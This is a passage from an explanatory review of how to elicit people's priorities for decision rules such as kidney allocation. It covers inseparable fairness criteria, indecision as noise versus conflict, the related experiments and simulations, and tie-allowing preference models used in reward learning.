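- If Ben gets the second good, choosing Ana raises the score from −0.72 to −0.02, a gap of 0.70.
- If Ana gets the second good, choosing Ana lowers the score from −0.02 to −0.32, a gap of −0.30.

The average is 0.20, so this person tends to choose Ana, and the same happens with the second good. A learner that assumes separable criteria infers that the person wants Ana to have as much as possible and recommends giving her both goods. That rule scores −0.32, while either balanced rule scores −0.02. Each answer was a reasonable guess without knowing the background, but together they lead to a rule the person would reject.

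For this example, Flanigan and Si need a mild extra assumption about how people combine gaps. Averaging the gaps satisfies it, and so does comparing the largest gap in each direction, which is 0.70 in Ana's favor and 0.30 in Ben's. Someone who judged by the worst case would find no positive evidence for either recipient.

The problem remains when there are more goods to share. With ten goods, a rule could meet the target exactly by giving Ana six. But the average gap for each good is still positive (0.04), so the learned rule gives Ana all ten.

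Unlike the egalitarian in the previous example, this person leaves evidence in the answers, and a learner that knew the criterion was proportionality could interpret it correctly. In more complicated problems, inseparable criteria can also produce answers that no separable model fits, including cycles. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the person is inconsistent, when the problem is how the questions were asked.

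### What people assume about the other cases

The cancellation in the egalitarian example requires the person to treat all background rules alike, which is a strong assumption. Nobody could consider all 524,288 possible backgrounds for a single question about 20 kidneys, and many of them are absurd policies that no hospital would adopt.

Even a slight departure from even odds has a large effect. Suppose the egalitarian puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. If she thinks there is a 55 percent chance that Ben will get the other good, her net evidence is 0.14 for Ana. If she thinks the chance is 45 percent, it is 0.04 for Ben. Her concern for equality now affects her answers, but whom it favors depends on her guess about who will get the other good.

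People might instead assume that the current policy will continue in all other cases. The table shows how the egalitarian would answer and what a learner that assumed separable criteria would recommend.

| Current policy | Her answer for the first good | Her answer for the second good | Learned rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben, Ben | 0.95 |
| Ana, Ben | Ana | Ben | Ana, Ben | 0 |
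| Ben, Ana | Ben | Ana | Ben, Ana | 0 |
| Ben, Ben | Ana | Ana | Ana, Ana | 0.85 |

If the current policy is already balanced, her answers leave it unchanged. If it is unequal, both answers correct the same imbalance, and together they produce the opposite one. When Ana currently gets everything, the learner ends up with the worst of all the rules.

The analyst could avoid this by updating the policy after each answer. Starting from "Ben, Ben", she would give Ana the first good and then give Ben the second, which would make the result balanced. But changing one case at a time can miss a better rule. Suppose the committee member has weights of 0.2 on years of life, 0.7 on equal treatment and 0.1 on inclusion. "Younger, younger" then has a total of 0.9, "older, older" has 0.7 and the mixed rules have 0.2. If the hospital starts with "older, older", changing either case alone lowers the total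 to 0.2, so she never reaches "younger, younger".

Telling people the background works better if the analyst varies it. When the egalitarian knows that Ben will get the second good, her net evidence is 0.95 for Ana. When she knows that Ana will get it, it is 0.85 for Ben. Her switch from Ana to Ben shows that she has an inseparable criterion. Equality contributes 0.90, which is half the distance between the two results, and family contributes the remaining 0.05. The analyst can estimate this 18 to 1 ratio from how often she gives each answer, without knowing her noise factor.

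With many cases, people would need a summary of the background. Research on fairness over time uses such summaries too. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) points out that the fairness of a sequence of decisions can depend on its whole history, and studies how a memory of past decisions lets standard step-by-step methods find fair policies. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight to keep the memory manageable.

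A survey could tell the committee member how many kidneys each age group has received. She could use that to judge inclusion, but to judge equal treatment she would need to know what happened in the matching case. So the analyst has to know roughly which criteria matter to her before choosing which summary to give her.

### What people do when they see only one case

Some experiments suggest that people pay less attention to the makeup of the whole group when they decide a single case. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020), in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, asked 500 online participants to imagine hiring for a technology company with five open positions. Some participants filled one position and others filled all five at once. Each position had the same three candidates in both conditions, at least two of them men. Participants who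 filled one position chose a woman 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for those who filled all five.

Making more decisions could have tired people or changed how they chose, so the researchers repeated the experiment and gave the first group four unrelated decisions, such as choosing between couches. The difference remained. In another experiment, participants recommended authors for a high school English course from a list of 25, eight of whom were women. Everyone ranked the authors in their head, but some reported their top five while others reported only the author in one of those five places, picked at random. Women made up 29.5 percent of the recommendations from people who reported five authors and 24.0 percent from people who reported one. This difference was only just statistically significant.

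Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to people overlooking diversity when they choose one person, since diversity is a property of a group. Drawing attention to diversity made the effect smaller, which supports this explanation. In Flanigan and Si's model, by contrast, people consider every background and the evidence cancels out. An analyst would see much the same result in both cases, because a criterion that matters to people when they choose a whole set has less influence on their separate choices. The experiments do not establish which of the two kinds of choice people would endorse after thinking about both.

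In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in dilemmas like the trolley problem, and the results suggested that they wanted cars to favour women over men and the young over the old. Using revised questions, Bigman and Gray found in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat different lives equally, ignoring gender, age and status. Someone who must choose between a man and a woman cannot express the view that gender should make no difference across cases. Offering equal treatment as an answer lets people state that view, but it also lets them avoid a hard choice, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of inseparability.

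### Comparing whole rules

Asking people to compare whole rules also avoids the problem. The egalitarian would prefer "Ana, Ben", with a total of 0.95, to "Ana, Ana", with a total of 0.10. That one answer would rule out the theory that she cares only about family.

Researchers have developed this approach for classifiers, which are rules that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve and those to refuse. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) describes how to learn what someone wants from a classifier by asking them which of two classifiers they prefer. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to fairness between groups. It summarises each classifier by its rates of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, so a person can compare two short lists of numbers instead of thousands of decisions.

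These summaries include whatever depends on the group rates, including many versions of proportionality, but they can still hide whether a rule treats like cases alike. Suppose four kidneys arrive in two pairs, and the kidneys within each pair match. One rule gives the first pair to younger patients and the second pair to older ones. Another gives each age group one kidney from each pair. Both rules give each age group two kidneys, but only the first treats like cases alike.

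Who answers the questions also matters. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* suggests that a company could run two classifiers on its users and treat the one with more engagement as preferred. That method compares whole rules but measures how people behave under each rule, which may differ from how they think the rule should work.

### The same problem in committee elections

Flanigan and Si know of no earlier paper that formally describes inseparability in the design of decision rules, but voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections. Voters electing a committee may care about its membership as a whole. In referendums, a voter might want a new library or a new swimming pool but not both. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) calls this the separability problem. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) notes that voting on each candidate separately works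 well only if voters' preferences are separable.

In *Complexities of electing diverse committees*, Ratliff and Saari (2014) discuss an election at Wheaton College in which every voter wanted a committee of both men and women, but they elected only men. Ratliff and Saari explain how this can happen with three voters and three seats.

| Voter | Social sciences | Natural sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
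| 1 | Ann | David | Fred |
| 2 | Bob | Carole | Fred |
| 3 | Bob | David | Ellen |

Each ballot includes one woman, but Bob, David and Fred each win by two votes to one. If all ballots with at least one man and one woman are equally likely, three voters elect a single-gender committee about 5.6 percent of the time, rising to nearly 8.8 percent as the number of voters grows. Under another common assumption about voters, the range is 3.6 to 6.25 percent.

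The Wheaton ballots also provide direct evidence that people have inseparable preferences. Voters ranked all eight possible committees. If a voter's preferences were separable, their favourite committee would contain the candidate they preferred for each seat and their least favourite would contain the other candidate, so the two committees would have no members in common. For more than half the voters, the two shared at least one member.

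In the three-voter example, the ballots were diverse, and the diversity disappeared only when the election combined them seat by seat. The egalitarian's concern for equality, by contrast, disappears even though she is the only person answering. Still, the possible remedies are similar. Voters could rank whole committees, but choosing four people from eight candidates means ranking 70 committees. Ratliff and Saari instead ask each voter only for their favourite committee and give extra weight to the candidate who makes it diverse. This works if the organisers know in advance what kind of diversity voters want.

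*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes a compromise by Nathanaël Barrot and Jérôme Lang, in which voters can make their approval of one candidate conditional on whether certain others are elected. In the kidney example, the committee member could similarly give two answers about the autumn kidney, one for each possible recipient in spring.

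## Whether indecision is a real state or only noise

The committee member would still waver sometimes even if she knew what the rule does in every other case. She might know that the kidney available in spring went to a younger patient and still hesitate over the one in autumn, or choose the younger patient on Monday and the older one on Thursday.

If her varying answers are noise, she has one ranking and reports it with random error, so she occasionally gets a close choice wrong when distracted. If they reflect conflict, strong criteria favour opposite patients, and her answer on a given day shows only how she settled the choice that day. An analyst needs to know which explanation is right, because averaging many answers removes random error but cannot show which patient she favours overall if she has never reached a verdict.

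### What each reading predicts

Under either reading, we would expect people to waver over hard questions, so showing that they waver isn't enough to tell which reading is right. The table lists where the two readings' predictions differ.

| | One ranking with random error | Conflict between criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | longest when the two scores are close, however little is at stake | longest when strong reasons oppose each other |
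| An "undecided" option | attractive when the scores are close | attractive when strong reasons oppose each other, even if one side is somewhat stronger |
| The same question again | reversals when the scores are close, with no trend over time | reversals on hard trade-offs, perhaps depending on which criterion comes to mind |
| A small improvement to one option | moves some answers towards that option | moves few answers or none |

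In theory, small improvements distinguish the two views most clearly. Suppose the committee member's weights are 0.4 on years of life, 0.2 on equal treatment and 0.4 on inclusion, so that "younger, younger" and a mixed rule both total 0.60. Three more years of life would raise the mixed rule's total to 0.65. In a random-utility model with a noise factor of 10, she would then choose the mixed rule 62 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

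In Flanigan and Si's model, with both thresholds at 0.25, the evidence would be 0.40 for the mixed rule and 0.35 for "younger, younger". She needs a difference of about 0.19 to prefer either, so she would still be in conflict. If she settles conflicts with a mental coin toss, she would still choose each rule half the time. But a researcher would need about 250 answers to each version of the question for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 62 percent, and few people could consider the same question afresh 500 times.

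Indifferent people waver too, so a good test would use two pairs of patients whose scores are equally close. In one pair the patients would be nearly identical, and in the other each would have a large advantage over the other in a different respect. A random-utility model predicts the same answers for both pairs. If indecision comes from conflicting criteria, people should find only the second pair difficult.

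### Putting off the choice

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir studied the link between conflict and delay in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), using several studies in which people could defer a decision, look for new alternatives or take a default option. Enlarging or improving the set of options could make people more likely to do one of these three things. For example, people might defer more often when they faced two options that involved a trade-off than when they faced only one.

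The noise reading has trouble explaining why adding an option would make people wait more often. Suppose a shopper can buy *x* or wait, and both have the same Bradley-Terry score, so she waits half the time. If the shop adds *y*, with the same score, the natural extension of the formula predicts that she will wait a third of the time. No random-utility model with fixed scores allows waiting to become more common, because whenever waiting beats both *x* and *y*, it also beats *x* alone. Conflict can explain an increase, because adding *y* gives her a reason to buy *y* that competes with her reason to buy *x*.

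A defender of the noise reading could reply that a second attractive product suggests there are more to find, which makes waiting more valuable. The finding itself is also in some doubt. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023) concludes that more research is needed to reveal a robust association between experimentally created conflict and deferral.

People can also defer for other reasons. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) notes that deferral is more likely when the options are close in attractiveness, as the noise reading predicts. Its title suggests that importance may also matter. Someone who puts off a decision about a kidney may just think it deserves more time.

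Response times are ambiguous in the same way. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand studied decisions about whether to help others at a cost to oneself. Intermediate decisions took longer than extreme ones, which they attribute to conflict between motives rather than deeper reflection. But people could also slow down because the options score nearly the same.

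A more direct method is to ask people whether they feel conflicted. In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) had people judge actions that save several lives by killing one person. According to Flanigan and Si, many participants reported conflict as they made each judgement. This shows that people recognise the feeling, but someone comparing two nearly equal totals might also report conflict.

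### When people may toss a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed online participants in the United States 15 pairs of kidney patients each, described by age, drinking and number of child dependents. One group of 62 could choose either patient or "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 percent.

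If the people who tossed a coin had no leaning, their votes would have split evenly had they been forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues tested this by counting each coin toss as half a vote for each patient. This gave the more popular patient in each pair 77 percent of the votes, compared with 83 percent in the group without a coin, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out the coin tosses didn't reproduce that group's result either, because the share rose to 89 percent.

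Suppose the two groups were alike, and everyone who chose a patient would have made the same choice without a coin. These figures then imply that the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time if forced to choose. A single ranking could still produce this result if people use the coin whenever two scores are close, because their forced choices would tend to favour the higher score.

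The pair of patients for which the coin was most popular is harder to explain that way. In the group with a coin, 35 people chose it, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. In the group without a coin, 54 of 60 chose the more popular patient. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 54 to 6 split implies a large gap in scores, yet more than half of the people who could avoid choosing between the patients did so.

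McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two kidney patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could toss a coin preferred to do that. Conflict between strong criteria doesn't explain this well, because it should have divided the forced answers more evenly. The difference of one drink was enough to break a tie, but perhaps not enough to justify denying someone a kidney. A coin gives both patients the same chance, so choosing it can express a view about fairness.

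Indecision can also be a way to avoid responsibility. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, participant P3 liked the idea of letting a computer do the "cold math" so as not to feel guilty about the result.

McElfresh and colleagues tried to separate such motives in a second study. They analysed 132 people who could toss a coin and 132 who could not, and each person answered 40 randomly generated pairs. Of those with a coin, 26 never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows the models that included a cause of indecision.

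| When the model predicts a coin toss | People for whom it did best |
|---|---|
| The two patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Both scores are high | 22 |
| The scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both scores are low | 8 |
| Neither patient is better by a set margin on every feature | 0 |

A neural network did best for 30 people, though we can't infer their reasons from that, and simpler baselines did best for the other six. The model in the last row, which was meant to represent conflict, was not the best for anyone. This is evidence against a crude version of the conflict reading, in which people get stuck whenever each patient has some advantage.

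Flanigan and Si call their version of conflict a hybrid of the "close" and "both high" models, which together did best for 51 people. But in the "both high" model, a person may toss a coin between two identical patients if both seem deserving, though no criterion favours either. The models were also hard to tell apart with so few answers. For a typical participant, the "both high" model gave each actual answer a probability of about 44 percent, compared with 43 percent for the "close" model, 39 percent for the conflict model and 33 percent for guessing.

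Economists have found that people sometimes randomise when only money is at stake. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2017 that a large majority of their participants gave different answers to the same question even when they had been told it would be repeated several times in a row. People are unlikely to forget or change their ranking between such repetitions, so many participants may have varied their answers on purpose.

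In a 2019 paper, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose between an uncertain prospect and a gamble with known odds, or leave the choice to a random device. As the known odds improve, someone with a complete ranking should be indifferent at no more than one point. Many participants used the device at several points. They may have had incomplete preferences or a taste for randomising, and it is hard to tell these apart from choices alone.

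### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people reverse their answers about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients on opposite sides and their features in a different order. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched their more common answer to it. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average.

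Their larger study analysed responses from 52 people and repeated each of the six pairs twice per session. Average stability was at least 99 percent on the three pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and between 86 and 88 percent on the three controversial pairs. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years and had no dependent. The first patient received 52.9 percent of all choices, but people gave their own more common answer 86.4 percent of the time. The near-even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people and only partly from individual indecision.

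Several simple kinds of error seem unlikely to explain the reversals. After each choice, participants saw which patient was about to receive the kidney and could go back, but they did so less than 2 percent of the time. Rushing doesn't seem to be the cause either, because on the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. The amount of information was not decisive, because choices were 99 percent stable on one uncontroversial pair that differed on all five features.

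Boerstler and colleagues found better support for an explanation based on close scores. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. This fits a single ranking with random error, but it also fits the conflict reading, because strong reasons that nearly cancel out can leave a small gap. The researchers add that some people may have been indifferent and could have switched patients without changing how they decide.

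Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between them. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. This was more common when the patients' scores were close, when the person seemed to use more features and, to a lesser extent, when the person took longer to answer.

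The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise, since it is related to how people think. But random error also causes more reversals when scores are close, so the link between close scores and reversals is not evidence against noise. The link between instability and the number of features is ambiguous too, because a model fitted to careless answers may spread its weights over many features even if the person was trying to use only one or two.

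Changes over time are more informative. Keswani and colleagues divided people by how stable their repeated answers were and by how similar the models fitted to their different sessions were. They found several patterns:

- The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. So did 49 others whose answers were stable but whose fitted models changed more.
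- Another 55 people reversed their answers often, but their fitted models stayed relatively similar and continued to use many features.
- The remaining 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably.

In the last group, models trained on one session became less accurate as people answered more questions. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. If people had one fixed ranking and a constant rate of random error, a model's predictions would be poor but would not get worse over time. So either these people's views were changing in some way, or they were becoming more careless. They answered faster than the 55 people who reversed often but kept similar models, which makes carelessness plausible.

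Relying on fewer features also has two possible explanations. People may have been tired and looked only at what they considered most important, or they may have worked out through practice what they cared about. An analyst should give more weight to the early answers in the first case and to the late answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, even when researchers collect those choices over several sessions.

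### What people say while they choose

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 participants and recorded their reasons as well as their choices. All 20 considered two patients, one who would gain 10 years and had a dependent, and another who would gain 20 years and had none. P5 described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and chose the patient who would gain more years. P13 thought "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose the patient who had waited longer. P14 chose the patient with a dependent, but said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

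A survey would record only which patient each participant chose. P5 and P13 both reached an impasse and resolved it by relying on a single feature, but they used different features and chose different patients. This fits the conflict reading, although P13's remark could also describe a tie between two totals. P14's discomfort is harder to explain as a tie, since people are rarely troubled by a choice between equally good options unless something important is lost either way.

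Most participants said that giving weights to features matched how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more. P12 tried to award points but struggled when the two patients came out equal. This is some evidence that people weigh criteria, but their weights may be too rough to settle close cases.

Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 transcripts and looked for signs of indecision in each of the three choices that every participant made. They coded the transcripts by hand and also with a language model, counting:

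- explicit statements that the choice was difficult
- self-correction
- extended back-and-forth between the patients
- long hedging before a choice
- discomfort at having to choose

Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one of these signs, and 8 showed them on at least two of the three choices. Keswani and colleagues counted only six who expressed uncertainty. Much of the difference probably comes from Flanigan and Si's broader definition. Their examples of hedging include "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have a clear preference and want to sound modest.

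The choices were also unusually hard. The interviewers built one from two features that each participant had called relevant, with each feature favouring a different patient. They took the other two from the controversial pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used. So the 18 out of 20 result shows that hesitation is easy to produce, but not how often people would hesitate over ordinary cases.

### Why strong reasons might not cancel out

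On the noise reading, reasons for and against an option move a person in opposite directions along one scale. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that positive and negative evaluations are separate, so a person can have a lot of both. Flanigan and Si based their separate tallies for each side on this idea.

Tetlock's value pluralism model distinguishes differentiation, how many relevant considerations a person recognises, from integration, how the person makes trade-offs between them. Tetlock thought that people avoid the effort of doing either unless the situation demands it, for example when they must justify their decision to others. Someone answering an anonymous survey might therefore notice only one value and feel no conflict, while a committee member who has to face patients' families might notice all of them.

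Making people accountable for their answers would be another way to test the two readings. Accountability should reduce reversals if they come from carelessness, but if they come from conflict, it might make people hesitate more, because they would notice more of the reasons on each side. The kidney surveys did not vary accountability. The longer response times in Boerstler and colleagues' study point towards conflict, but people may have spent longer on pairs they already found difficult.

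Some people refuse to make certain trade-offs. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) call values "protected" when people treat them as firm limits instead of weighing them against other goods. Tetlock calls exchanges "taboo trade-offs" when people consider them wrong even to contemplate because they involve a sacred value. For example, many people would refuse to discuss how large a donation should move a rich patient to the front of the kidney queue.

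A person with a protected value can look very decisive when only one option violates it. She will reject that option quickly every time, and small improvements will not change her mind. Her answers would be as stable as those of someone with precise weights. But if both options violate a protected value, she may be unable to choose, and larger benefits on either side might not help.

An "undecided" option would not distinguish this person from someone whose reasons are balanced. She might also choose it because she firmly believes that nobody should make the trade-off. Counting her answer as half a vote for each option would misrepresent her.

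### Preferences built by the question

A third account rejects the noise reading's assumption that a ranking exists before anyone asks about it. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often form preferences while answering. On this account, the committee member works out how much a year of life is worth to her when she needs an answer, and how the question is asked affects that answer.

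The best evidence for this account is that some answers change in a predictable direction. For example, Lemli and Landy's participants gave extra priority to a treatment's effectiveness in matching tasks. Random error around one ranking would not favour effectiveness in one format more than another. Conflict might make people easier to influence because their weights aren't settled, but it doesn't explain why matching favours effectiveness in particular.

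Conflict may be what leads people to construct a preference. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people look for reasons, and sometimes invent them, to resolve a conflict and justify their choice to themselves and others. P5 and P13 may have done this when each settled on one feature.

Urminsky and Kivetz make a related proposal about choices in which a person must sacrifice one goal for another. They argue that people do not readily resolve such conflicts by working out a trade-off, and instead look for a justification from outside it. In their account, the presence of a justification matters much more than its size. If they are right, the small-improvement test should be interpreted with care, because adding three years to a patient's expected 28 years might change nothing, while a trivial new difference, such as one drink a week, might give people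 an excuse to choose.

Comparing a person's answers from one day to the next should also help to separate the accounts. If people have lasting criteria, models fitted to different sessions of the same person should agree much more than models fitted to different people. Boerstler and colleagues found only a small difference. In their larger study, two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with about 73 percent for models of two different people. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the figure was 89 percent.

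The small difference fits the idea that people partly rebuild their preferences each time they answer. But the simulated participants made no mistakes, so random error could explain some of the gap between 80 and 89 percent. People also cannot be constructing every answer from scratch, because they gave the same answer to the uncontroversial pairs at least 99 percent of the time. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer.

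The accounts may apply to different parts of the same decision. A person may have lasting criteria that settle easy cases, no fixed weights for hard ones, and a method of choosing that depends on the question and includes some random error. Flanigan and Si allow for this by modelling people's priorities separately from the way they respond to questions. They note that when answers vary between formats, people's priorities, their way of responding, or both may have changed.

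## What forced answers cost and what could be asked instead

When a survey offers only two answers, the committee member has to pick a patient even if she is undecided, and the analyst treats her answer as a preference. To estimate how much harm this does, Flanigan and Si simulated people whose true weights they knew and checked how well a learning algorithm could recover those weights.

### Simulated people who have to choose

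In each simulated case, a decision rule must pick one of five candidates. Each candidate has five features with random values between 0 and 1, and each criterion favours candidates with more of one feature. All the criteria are perfectly separable, so any loss comes from indecision rather than the background rule. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with a randomly drawn set of true weights.

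The learner keeps a large sample of possible weights and updates it after every answer. Before each question, it scores 50 random pairs of candidates and picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It models answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a noise factor of 10, and stops once its estimate has barely moved for five questions in a row.

Both thresholds are 0.25, so the simulated people are sometimes indifferent or in conflict. When they have a preference, they answer as the learner expects. When they are undecided, they choose at random, follow the most important criterion that settles the choice on its own, or choose the candidate who most resembles them.

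| What undecided people do | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top criterion | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour whoever resembles them | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is the average loss over 300 random cases, as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss in any possible case, as a share of the largest possible difference.

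The estimated weights were further off than the average regret suggests. The errors on all five weights can add up to at most 2, and the three habits produced totals of about 0.28 to 0.48, or 14 to 24 percent of that maximum. A total error of 0.28 could turn the committee member's weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 into 0.44, 0.2 and 0.36. "Younger, younger" would then score 0.64 and a mixed rule 0.58, although by her true weights the mixed rule wins by 0.65 to 0.50.

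Two of the habits biased the estimates in a predictable direction. When people followed their top criterion, the learner overestimated that criterion's weight by 0.13 on average, and did so in 38 of the 40 runs. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the estimated weights shifted towards their own features in 35 runs. When people tossed a coin, the errors had no particular direction.

### Why the average hides large mistakes

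A moderate error in the weights changes few choices. Suppose someone weights years of life gained at 0.8 and time on the waiting list at 0.2, with both features measured from 0 to 1, and a learner estimates 0.9 and 0.1. The two sets of weights rank a pair of patients differently only if one patient's lead on waiting time is between four and nine times the other's lead on years gained. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens in about 4 percent of random pairs.

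But the loss on one of those pairs can be substantial. Suppose patient A leads by 0.12 on years gained, while patient B leads by 1, the maximum, on waiting time. B is ahead by 0.104 under the true weights, but A is ahead by 0.008 under the learned weights. A hospital that used the learned weights would choose A every time such a pair came up, each time losing about a tenth of the largest possible difference between two patients.

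Average regret is therefore a poor guide for anyone who worries about patients in unusual positions. The average also depends on which cases are typical. In the simulations, the features vary independently, but if real candidates who are strong on one criterion tend to be weak on another, more choices will depend on the exact weights.

People who answer by tossing a coin lose less on average than people who follow their top criterion, but more in the worst case. Flanigan and Si explain that random errors can lead a learner to put weight on a feature that hardly matters to the person, and in some cases that feature decides the outcome. A learner that overweights the top criterion at least errs towards something the person cares about.

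The simulated people also tended to put most of their weight on one criterion. Flanigan and Si drew each person's five weights from a distribution in which the largest weight is at least 0.6 on average. Someone with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would probably be in conflict more often, so forced answers might distort her weights more than they did in these simulations.

### Letting people say they are undecided

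We can learn more from an undecided answer than from a forced one. Suppose a person has two criteria, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, and compares two patients who each lead by 1 on a different criterion. If the conflict threshold is 0.4 and we ignore noise, she prefers the first patient when *w* is at least 0.7, prefers the second when *w* is at most 0.3, and is otherwise in conflict. A forced answer would show at best whether *w* is above or below 0.5, but a report of conflict shows that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. If she is also in conflict when the second patient's lead is only 0.5, *w* must be between 0.30 and 0.54.

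Flanigan and Si tested learners that used undecided answers against two alternatives. One received only forced answers, from ideal respondents who always followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The other dropped every question on which the person was undecided. The table shows the results with both thresholds at 0.4.

| Learner | Average regret after 25 questions | Total weight error after 100 questions |
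|---|---|---|
| Uses undecided answers | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Receives ideal forced answers | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Drops undecided answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |

The first learner's weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. Dropping undecided answers biases the sample, because the questions that remain are those on which the person had strong and lopsided evidence. A learner that treats the remaining answers as ordinary ones may never reach the true weights, however many it collects. With thresholds of 0.6, its error after 100 questions was 0.62, compared with 0.012 for the learner that used undecided answers.

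Asking people to separate conflict from indifference barely sped up learning, so a survey could offer a single "undecided" button unless the analyst wants the distinction for its own sake. The learner did nearly as well when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Ideal forced answers worked better only at the highest thresholds, where people are undecided about most questions. But that result assumes that these people still answer exactly as the formula predicts when forced to choose.

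The gains depend on honest and very precise reports. In the response model, a person reports indifference exactly when the total evidence is below the threshold, and noise affects only the other answers. Each report of indifference therefore puts an exact limit on the weights. No real person could be that precise, so the error of 0.014 is probably optimistic. The learner also chose its own questions to get a mix of decisive and undecided answers. Flanigan and Si note that a random list of questions might produce less useful reports of indecision.

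They also acknowledge that people might overuse the undecided option to save effort. In the two-criterion example, suppose *w* is 0.8 but the person clicks "undecided" because she is tired. A learner that ignored noise would infer that *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7, which rules out the true value. People can cause the same problem even when they aren't trying to save effort. In the coin experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, many people tossed a coin to decide between two patients even though nearly everyone in the group forced to choose had picked the same one.

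Forcing an answer doesn't prevent lazy answers, since a tired person can click on a patient at random. An analyst could instead include a few pairs in which one patient is far ahead on every criterion. Nobody should be conflicted or indifferent about these pairs, so people who often choose "undecided" for them are probably not trying, or object to choosing at all. Asking for a short reason after each undecided answer would also make that option less of a way to save effort.

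### Models that allow ties

Statisticians found ways to include undecided answers in the Bradley-Terry model long ago. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added a number $\theta$, which is at least 1, that makes it harder for either option to win:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j}$$

The probability that neither option wins is the probability of a tie. In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a different formula, with a number $\nu$ that controls how common ties are:

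$$P(i \sim j) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

Here the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Davidson considered this property desirable. In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are close.

With $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, both models give two equal options a one-third chance of a tie, but they give different chances of a tie when one option has a score of 9 and the other a score of 1.

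| Model | Stronger option wins | Weaker option wins | Tie | Stronger option's share if we drop ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 10% | none | 90% |
| Rao-Kupper | 82% | 5% | 13% | 94% |
| Davidson | 69% | 8% | 23% | 90% |

Whether an analyst can safely ignore undecided answers depends on how the indecision arises. If Davidson's model is right, the analyst can drop the ties and recover the correct scores from the remaining answers, but if the Rao-Kupper model is right, dropping them exaggerates the gap between the options' scores.

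Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when people follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to choose. They assume that people who would have declared a tie pick either option with equal probability. In the example, people then choose the stronger option 88 percent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model infers a score ratio of about 7.5 instead of 9. In general, if $\Delta$ is the true gap between the logarithms of the scores, the estimated gap is

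$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + \ln\left(\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}\right)$$

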